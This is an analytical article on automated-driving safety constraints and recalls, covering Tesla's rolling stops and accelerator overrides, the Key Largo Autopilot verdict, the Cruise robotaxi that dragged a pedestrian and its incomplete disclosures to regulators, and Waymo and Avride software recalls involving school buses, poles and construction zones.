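Tesla had replaced a simple rule, to make a full stop, with several conditions that the software had to judge. Many human drivers also roll through empty junctions, and at walking pace a car can stop within a few metres. But a full stop also protects people the driver or software has not noticed. If the software overlooks a child behind a parked car, the conditions for rolling through appear to be met, and the car skips the stop that might have prevented a collision.

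Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature, so the recall was based on the risk and the breach of traffic law. Tesla disabled the feature with a software update. The fix was simple because the software still included the ordinary rule of stopping at every stop sign.

### What pressing the accelerator does

Drivers can also override a protection while the car is moving, sometimes without meaning to. If a driver presses the accelerator with adaptive cruise control on, the car speeds up, and the system does not brake until the driver releases the pedal. The car then returns to its set speed. Steering assistance may stay on throughout. In the Tesla involved in the Williston crash, a driver could press the accelerator to exceed even the 45 mph cap that applied when the car could not determine the speed limit.

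Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate function, and a light press on the accelerator does not necessarily cancel it. Manufacturers commonly let a hard press cancel it, because the driver may be trying to escape danger, for instance by clearing a level crossing, or may know that the car is braking for a harmless object.

The pedal shows only what the driver's foot is doing. A driver who presses it to overtake is probably watching the road, but one who presses it while reaching for something on the floor sends the same signal, and the car stops braking when the driver most needs it to. A car with a camera on the driver could tell these cases apart more often. It could, for example, let the accelerator cancel braking only if the driver is looking ahead, though a mistaken camera reading could then stop a driver from escaping a real danger.

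Steering can also cause an accidental override. In Autopilot, turning the wheel hard enough switches off Autosteer but leaves cruise control on, so the car maintains its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA examined 446 crashes from 2018 to 2022 in detail and found 55 in which the driver appeared to have done this without realising. Of those, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. The systems from other companies that NHTSA tested paused lane centring when the driver steered, then resumed it automatically.

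### Key Largo and the 2026 override crash

A crash in Key Largo, Florida, led to a trial over how much responsibility remains with the manufacturer after a driver overrides the system. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot reached a T-junction at about 62 mph. The driver's foot was on the accelerator as he reached for his dropped phone. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light, went off the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

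Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chose to let drivers use it elsewhere, and that its marketing encouraged drivers to trust it too much. Tesla blamed the driver alone. It argued that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

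In August 2025 the jury found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at about $129 million and Tesla's share at about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but the award is not final while an appeal remains open.

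The jury evidently did not accept that pressing the accelerator transferred all responsibility to the driver. But the verdict doesn't establish that the car would have braked if he had lifted his foot, since the software would still have had to detect the end of the road or the parked Tahoe in time. A road restriction would have kept Autopilot off on that road whether or not the software could have done so. The driver might then have been less willing to look away from the road for his phone.

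The NTSB is examining a more recent fatal crash, in which a Tesla driver overrode the car's automation. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reported in July that investigators had established the override and that NHTSA was also investigating. The override explains part of what happened, but it is not a finding of probable cause. How much the override matters depends on whether the driver meant to take over, what the car was about to do, and whether AEB could still act.

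### How much authority should the driver have?

Manufacturers have good reasons to leave some decisions to the driver. The driver is legally responsible at Level 2 and can see things the car cannot, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Maps and sign readings are sometimes wrong, and it would be dangerous for a car to slow suddenly to 25 mph on a motorway because it had misread a sign. Drivers also need to be able to overrule software that brakes for harmless objects. A steering aid may prevent some crashes on ordinary roads, so strictly limiting where it can be used could reduce safety. The NTSB acknowledged that Ford's 20 mph tolerance lets drivers accept responsibility for their own speed.

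The NTSB replies that drivers cannot be expected to judge the risk well, because they would need to know how well a particular car's sensors detect a stationary object in the dark at a particular speed. Ford's manual did not mention the speed above which ACC ignored stopped vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made a similar argument in comments that the NTSB quoted after Williston: "Driving automation systems should self-enforce their use within the operational design domain". People in other vehicles also bear the risk without having agreed to it.

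The NTSB is less consistent about whether drivers understand the limits. In 2017 it concluded that the Williston driver's use of Autopilot showed a lack of understanding of them. In 2026 it stated that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities had not been a factor in the Ford crashes or in its earlier Level 2 investigations. Its case for hard constraints holds either way, because drivers either had not learned the limits from the manual or knew them and did not change their behaviour.

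Most of the manufacturers' arguments support letting the driver take control from the automation much more strongly than they support letting the automation run without its protections. A driver who wants to travel on a road with crossing traffic, or with automatic emergency braking off, can drive manually. Requiring manual driving in those cases would be less convenient, but the driver would still control where the car goes and how fast.

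The accelerator is a harder case because the driver may need it in an emergency and has no time to change a setting first. A brief, deliberate press should probably still override the car's braking. This reasoning does not apply to a setting that lasts a whole trip, because the driver chooses it before knowing what will be on the road.

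## What the vehicle does after a first impact: the Cruise crash in San Francisco

A robotaxi has no driver, so its software determines whether it moves after a crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped with her underneath, then started moving again a twentieth of a second later to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

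Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), had been charging for driverless rides since June 2022. After the crash, it commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to review the car's behaviour. Cruise (2024) published both reviews in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Exponent uses the terms "root cause" and "contributing factor" much as the NTSB does. However, it worked for Cruise and relied on Cruise's data, and the published version of its report omits details Cruise considers confidential.

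### A pedestrian the car had tracked for 35 seconds

At 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car and a Nissan Sentra were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right lane. Both drove forward when the light turned green. A pedestrian then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled.

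Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, merged the data from the two reviews into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The table lists the main events before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 5.5 mph | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| 5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| 4.8 | about 15 mph | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan meet |
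| 2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| 0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| 0.25 | 19.1 mph | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The Cruise car's front bumper hits her |

Cruise's software had detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before this impact. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, it correctly classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her steadily until the Nissan hit her. But it compared other road users' predicted paths only with the car's own, so it did not treat the imminent collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian as a danger, even though it had the information to predict it.

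After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. It finally braked because it detected an unidentified object in the road ahead.

Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. Stopping in time was therefore physically possible, as Koopman concludes, but she landed in the lane at that same moment, so the software would have had no time to process what it detected. A car that reacted only once she landed would probably still have hit her, though at a lower speed.

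The Nissan's collision with the pedestrian gave an earlier warning, just over two seconds before the Cruise car's last chance to brake. Exponent concluded that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking calculation. By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from where it later hit the pedestrian when the Nissan struck her, and it could have stopped in less than 7 metres.

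Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more convincing. Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and a little over a second to brake. On those figures, a reasonable driver who reacted to the Nissan's impact would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman objects that the industry promotes automated cars for their superior sensors and reactions, while Exponent judges this one sometimes as a robot and sometimes as a person.

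He also criticises the car for more than doubling its speed while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane. The software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, but California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed for the pedestrian's safety. The higher speed also left less time to react to anything unexpected. Exponent listed the software's failure to anticipate that she might come back into the lane as a contributing factor, but not the acceleration.

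### How the software chose to pull over

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car pulled over out of traffic after many collisions, and stopped and stayed where it was after others. Its response depended on what it had hit, which part of the car took the impact, and how severe the collision seemed.

The software classed whatever the car had hit as either a large object, such as a motor vehicle, or a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. It put anything it could not identify in the second group, so it treated the object as a possible person even though it no longer recognised a pedestrian. Exponent therefore found that the unstable classification did not contribute to the car moving.

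The software got the location of the impact wrong because it relied on where its tracking data had placed nearby objects just before the collision. By then the pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that the lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The tracking data put her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact although she was in front of it.

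The software rated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one. It responded with an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road, instead of an emergency stop.

A second error then set the car in motion. It had already stopped in the outermost lane, which should have qualified as an acceptable place to stop. But the software's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software kept driving. Exponent called the misclassification of the collision as a side impact the root cause of this movement and the map error a contributing factor.

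With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, but only because it happened to be in the rightmost lane. If it had been in an inner lane, the same mistake about the impact would have made it pull over with the pedestrian underneath, even with a correct map.

### The unwritten condition

A vehicle that may have hit a person should not move until its driver, human or automated, knows where that person is. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

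Cruise's software partly implemented the rule, since it would have kept the car in place after a frontal impact with a possible person. But it used the point of impact in place of the person's position and, as far as Exponent's report shows, did not require that position to be certain. Tracking data based on one visible leg was enough for the car to move.

The safety constraint in this crash was missing rather than disabled. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software worked as designed, but it had wrong information about where the pedestrian was.

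Even when the software correctly identifies a side impact, pulling over may not be safe. If a car clips a cyclist with its front wing, the cyclist may fall in front of the rear wheel. Koopman proposes a stricter condition, that the car should not move at all until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, is unambiguous.

### The signs that she was under the car

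The software had considerable evidence that something was wrong, some of it before the car set off again. It had tracked a pedestrian a few metres away, lost track of her, and then detected a collision with a possible person. The table lists what the car's systems registered next.

| Seconds after impact | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 onwards | A side camera shows her feet and lower legs | The software briefly detects the legs but does not classify or track them |
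| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her and the anti-lock brakes activate | The car stops at 1.78 seconds, then moves off at 1.83 |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's movement and traction control activates | The car keeps moving |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel's rotation no longer matches the others | The software registers a fault and begins to stop the car |

Each wheel signal is ambiguous by itself, because anti-lock brakes can activate on a wet road and a wheel can spin on gravel. Just after a collision with what may have been a person, these signals are much stronger evidence that someone is trapped, but the software did not combine them with the collision information to reach that conclusion.

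The car reached 7.7 mph while dragging the pedestrian and stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact because it had detected a problem with its own movement. According to Quinn Emanuel's review, the software could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) or one block to find a place to stop. Exponent says the fault triggered an "immediate stop", but Koopman points out that Cruise itself describes this fault response as a gradual slowdown, which fits the recorded three seconds better.

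Cruise also had remote operators in Arizona, who connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. By then it was already pulling over on its own. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one operator recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", but Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operators to check this.

### Why pulling over is usually the safer choice

A car that stays in a traffic lane after a minor collision may cause another one. It also holds up traffic and may block an ambulance or a fire engine. If another vehicle scraped the side of their car and nobody was hurt, a sensible driver would move to the edge of the road, so Cruise's rule was reasonable for such cases.

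Cruise's robotaxis had repeatedly stopped in San Francisco's streets and got in the way of emergency crews, and the city had complained publicly. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the decision to make the cars pull over so readily, but neither review establishes that it did.

The pull-over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that SAE's definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the safest available state that the name suggests. A car parked at the kerb satisfies this definition even if it has dragged someone there. In San Francisco the car had already stopped, and it caused further harm when it moved again to pull over.

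A rule that keeps the car in place also has drawbacks. Because Cruise's software treated every unidentified small object as a possible person, a car that hit a cardboard box might block a lane until somebody cleared it to move. On a fast road at night, a stationary car could put its passengers and the injured person at risk of a second collision.

Koopman proposes that the vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. On a street with a 25 mph limit, a wait of ten or twenty seconds would have done little harm, and the operators were connected within five seconds. But remote staff can also misjudge a crash. Cruise's incident team first rated this one as minor, based on information from its remote assistance centre. An operator would therefore need clear instructions to look for the person before letting the car move, and a camera view that makes this possible.

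### The company's account and Koopman's

Quinn Emanuel's review states that the crash would not have happened if the Nissan's driver had not hit the pedestrian first. Koopman calls this "narrowly true" but a poor guide to safety engineering, because automated cars will regularly face dangers that others create. Cruise employees called it unrealistic to expect the car to foresee such a sequence. Koopman replies that a pedestrian standing in a traffic lane with a car heading towards her is already a warning, whatever happens next.

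The two accounts come closest to agreeing on the dragging. Exponent accepts that an attentive human would have done better, and Cruise attributed the robotaxi's movement to a defect in its own software. The Nissan driver's actions may explain why the pedestrian was in the robotaxi's path, but they don't explain why the robotaxi moved again after stopping.

Koopman also argues that Cruise removed safety drivers too early. He says a safety driver could have slowed down when the pedestrian became stranded, and would very probably have kept the car still after it ran over her. The claim about keeping the car still is stronger, because a safety driver may miss a developing hazard, as the inattentive Tempe operator did, but the bump of a wheel going over a person is difficult to ignore.

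### The software remedy

Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. It said that after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, the car could pull over when it should have remained stationary. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), which acknowledged the recall, states more generally that further movement after a crash can injure someone or cause another crash.

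According to Cruise, the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, but the recall report does not explain how. The update may have made the software locate impacts more accurately, or it may have kept the car in place whenever a person's position was uncertain. Only the second change would have added the missing constraint, because the first would still have relied on the software locating the person correctly.

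Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles. The company's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and on 3 October he and the chief operating officer decided not to ground the fleet while engineers worked on a fix. At Cruise's estimated rate, however, a fleet of 10,000 robotaxis each driving 50,000 miles a year would have between 5 and 50 such collisions annually.

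The recall covered only the car's behaviour after a collision. NHTSA had opened a broader investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, prompted partly by reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, three of them causing injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's business operations, without a finding on whether the cars had been cautious enough before a collision.

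### What Cruise told regulators, and the end of the service

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel found that staff planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions instead of describing what had happened. Connection problems interrupted the video in the meeting with NHTSA and, according to Cruise's staff, in the one with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in either meeting. City officials saw the video clearly that afternoon and immediately asked why the car had moved.

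Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but its first two written crash reports to the agency omitted the dragging. It also kept telling journalists that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", even after its leaders had learned otherwise.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It cited the danger from the cars' behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the pull-over. Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere two days later. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

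Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. The firm had not interviewed the regulators. Smith (2024) also points out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the CPUC and $1.5 million to NHTSA over its incomplete disclosures. That November it also admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more lenient conclusion about intent.

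GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise had installed the repaired software in test cars with human supervisors, but it never resumed its driverless service, where the software alone would have determined whether a car moved after a crash.

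## Traffic rules that depend on context, and software fixes that did not hold

A robotaxi company that finds a fault can update the software in every car it owns within days or weeks. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, did this or restricted its cars' operation in at least six recalls between February 2024 and July 2026. In several of these cases, the car had detected a school bus, a pole or flood water but drove on. Some kinds of incident happened again after the fix.

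Most of the incidents hurt nobody. The table covers Waymo's recalls and one by Avride, a smaller robotaxi developer that works with Uber.

| Incidents | Collisions | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, 2025–26 | None reported | None reported |
| Waymo car and a utility pole, May 2024 | 1 | Damage to the car, no injuries |
| Waymo cars and gates, chains or similar barriers, 2022–24 | 16 | No injuries |
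| Two Waymo cars and a towed pickup, December 2023 | 2 | No injuries |
| Waymo car on a flooded road, April 2026 | None reported | None reported; the car was empty |
| Waymo cars in freeway construction zones, April and May 2026 | None reported | None reported |
| Avride cars in Dallas and Austin, up to May 2026 | 16 | One minor injury |

A Waymo car caused minor injuries to a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, but NHTSA (2026) describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV and mentions no school bus.

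### School buses and the rule against blocking them

A car may normally drive around a bus stopped at the kerb, but when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. On an undivided road, this includes drivers coming the other way. The rule applies even when nobody is visible, because children may be about to cross from in front of the bus, where drivers cannot see them. An automated car can therefore break this law even if it reliably brakes for every pedestrian it detects.

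On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing students getting off, the arm that keeps children from walking close to the front bumper, and the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

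Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. Its cars had a feature to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This is useful when a car is in the way of a bus trying to pull out. But a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

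The feature already existed. Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August that changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes wrongly classified the vehicle as blocking a bus, and the rule against blocking buses could then override the stopping rule. By this account, the constraint was still in the system, but an update to another part of the software had disabled it.

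A fault like this is easy to miss in testing. Engineers who update a predictor will naturally check whether its predictions have improved, and the predictions may have improved on average. To find this fault, the engineers would also have had to check how the planner responded to the new predictions at a stopped school bus. In its filing, Waymo does not describe the tests it ran before the August release.

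Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, after noticing that more of the company's cars were passing school buses. The company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software was meant to stop the cars from prioritising getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus with active signals. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

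The company also argued that the car's sensors could still detect and avoid people while it was passing a bus. Detection reduces the risk, but the rule also protects people the sensors have missed, as does the full stop that Tesla's software skipped.

### Austin asks Waymo to stop at school hours

The Austin school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars in the autumn of 2025, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In a letter quoted by The Robot Report, the Austin district wrote that one car drove on "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road. The district also wrote that five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem.

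These five incidents are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem, because some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet. NHTSA already knew of the letter on 24 November, only a week after Waymo finished installing the update.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during student pickup and drop-off. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall but refused to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

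Pausing service during school hours would have kept Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses at those times, whether or not the software worked. Waymo would have lost some busy hours on school days, and its riders would have travelled some other way, many of them with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. Education Week (2026) reported that some of the security videos show human drivers doing so alongside the automated cars. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall, but the filing gives no figures.

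### The remote assistant's answer

Another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the fix was put in place. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different failure from the one in the recall filing.

The bus had stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

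The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives the software information or advice without driving the car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Six vehicles in all passed the bus without a crash, including one that had been waiting behind the Waymo car.

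The software stopped the vehicle and sent a human agent the question on which the rule depends, but the agent answered incorrectly. The NTSB has not explained why, and it has not yet determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents. The agent may have had a poor view of the lights, too little time or a badly designed screen.

The incident also raises the question of whether one agent's word should be enough to send a car past a school bus if the car's own sensors have registered flashing lights. Waymo could let agents tell a car to stay where it is but require stronger evidence, such as a second agent's agreement, before they can tell it to pass a bus that may have active signals. A car might then wait several minutes behind a bus whose lights were stuck on, but that seems a minor drawback at a school bus stop.

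About six weeks before the January incident, NHTSA sent Waymo a letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), asking for the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant could decide to proceed despite a stopped school bus. The agency also asked how Waymo designs changes to the assistants' interface. The recall report filed a week after the letter does not mention remote assistance.

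### Recall query RQ26006

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a manufacturer's remedy was adequate. NHTSA reported that most of the school-bus incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the fix. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

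Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes this reply and reports that the total number of incidents is withheld as confidential in NHTSA's document.

NHTSA's statement shows that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update, but not that the update had no effect. Waymo had put the faulty software into broad use in mid-September 2025, so there were only about two months of incidents before the fix was complete, and almost a year after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following year. Sixty per cent would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 2.5. The real figures could show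 a rise instead.

Waymo's figure is also hard to interpret, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it. The first incident that Waymo linked to the fault, which happened on the same day as the one in Atlanta, led to no citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Still, if the cars were passing buses as often as in the previous autumn, districts with cameras on their buses would probably have caught some of them after schools reopened.

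### An object the software detected but did not avoid

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface where cars could drive.
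2. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Planning software often needs such an estimate because a car that avoided all contact would brake for every plastic bag and falling leaf. The planner therefore weighs the harm of hitting an object against the drawbacks of avoiding it.

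A simple planner might multiply the probability of contact by the damage score, then compare the result with a penalty for the delay and awkward manoeuvre of steering around the object. Suppose the penalty is 5, a plastic bag scores 1, and a pole should score 1,000. If contact is certain unless the car steers away, the car drives into the bag, because 1 is less than 5, but steers around the pole. If the software gives the pole a score of 1, the car will hit it, even if the sensors locate it exactly and the planner calculates correctly. These numbers are only an illustration, and Waymo's planner is certainly more complicated.

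After the Tempe crash, Driscoll suggested sorting objects into those a car must not hit and those it may hit. The Phoenix crash shows that this helps only if the software classifies each object correctly.

*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a safety-engineering blog, concludes that the software had correctly identified the pole and that a setting marked all utility poles as acceptable to hit. The post describes part of this as speculation. The recall report supports a low score for this pole but doesn't establish that every utility pole had one. The software may have scored objects individually and misjudged this pole.

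If poles in general did have low scores, the other three conditions would explain why Waymo's cars had not been hitting them regularly. Most poles stand behind a kerb, which the map shows as a hard edge, or close to something else the car avoids. These protections would have hidden the mistake until a car pulled over in an alley without a kerb. The blog post's similar lesson for testing is that a car may pass a pole safely in normal driving and still hit one while pulling over.

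Waymo changed both the software and the map. The map update added a hard edge around poles, so the car would treat them as the end of the road. If a pole is too new to be on the map, the car depends on the software update, which Waymo said would improve its response to poles and similar permanent objects.

### Gates and chains

Waymo's cars also hit gates, chains across driveways and similar barriers. NHTSA had identified seven such collisions when it wrote to Waymo in May 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more. NHTSA wrote in the letter that several of the incidents under investigation involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

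Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) gives less detail about the cause than the pole report. Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded to the detection. These two failures need different repairs. A thin chain reflects little light or radar energy, so the sensors may hardly register it, whereas a car might detect a gate but expect it to open or treat it as harmless. The filing does not give the number of collisions of each kind or connect any of them to a damage score.

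The new software reached every car by 26 December 2024, and Waymo filed the recall, for 1,212 vehicles, the following May. Waymo claimed only that the update had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported that NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing this recall and the one for the pole. The investigation had covered more than these collisions, and *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* gives a final count of 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury.

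In the same month, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park, then moved forward at about 2 mph and touched it. The federal crash report, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, records property damage and no injuries. A single collision is consistent with Waymo's claim of a reduced likelihood. But as with the school buses, the car stopped correctly and then set off too soon. It had evidently detected the barrier, so better detection alone would not have prevented the contact.

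### Avride: changing lanes without yielding

NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride on 6 May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, all of which happened with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. According to The Machine Record, a register of such cases, Avride's cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, failed to slow down for slow or stopped vehicles, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. One person suffered a minor injury in Dallas in December 2025. NHTSA wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride replied that incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage.

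In August Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles because it might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The company had already released three updates between 5 January and 26 March. According to Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), these limited sideways manoeuvres, restricted which lane the car could aim for, and blocked lane changes when the software identified a potential conflict.

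The last of these adds the missing constraint directly, but it works only if the software detects the other vehicle and predicts its path correctly. Avride's description of the defect also covers only the first of the three behaviours NHTSA had listed. It omits stopped vehicles and objects partly blocking the lane, although Avride may have dealt with those in other updates.

In April 2026, after the third update, an Avride car in Austin was in a collision at 11 mph while trying to move left around a stationary work truck. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* lists property damage and no injuries. The updates were meant to make this kind of manoeuvre safer, but the crash does not establish that the Avride car failed to yield, and the other driver may have been at fault.

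### Why a fix can cover the incident and miss the rule

A robotaxi company can replay a recorded mistake in simulation, as Uber did after the Tempe crash, and change the software until the car behaves correctly. It can then send the update to its whole fleet, which is a great advantage over recalls that depend on owners to get the repair. But the car also has to obey the traffic rule in situations nobody has recorded.

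In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the software could mispredict the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. Two human drivers might also have made this error, but every car in Waymo's fleet was prone to it because they all used the same predictor.

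Waymo's construction-zone recall involved a problem that returned in a slightly different form. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

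The filing doesn't explain why the April measures failed to prevent the May incidents. A likely reason is that advance knowledge of planned closures does little to help a car that gives a row of cones lower priority than another hazard. Waymo's June update changed that priority. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which is closer to a general rule because it doesn't require certainty.

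Waymo took a different approach to flooded roads. In April 2026, one of its cars on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, and slowed down but did not stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that leaves the software fault in place but keeps cars away from such roads when and where flooding is likely, while engineers work on a final remedy.

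The published documents allow a rough comparison between the November 2025 fix and the ways a car might end up passing a school bus.

| What could make the car pass the bus | Documented? | Does the described fix address it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software determines that it is blocking the bus | Yes, in Waymo's recall filing | Yes |
| A remote assistant says the signals are off | Yes, in the NTSB's account | Not mentioned |
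| The software fails to recognise the lights or stop arm | Not in these documents | Not mentioned |

Waymo's update also contained "other enhancements" around school buses, which may cover more than is described in the table. As described, the fix removes only one reason for the car to move. A general rule would keep the car stopped, whatever reason it had to move, until it had good evidence that the bus's signals were off.

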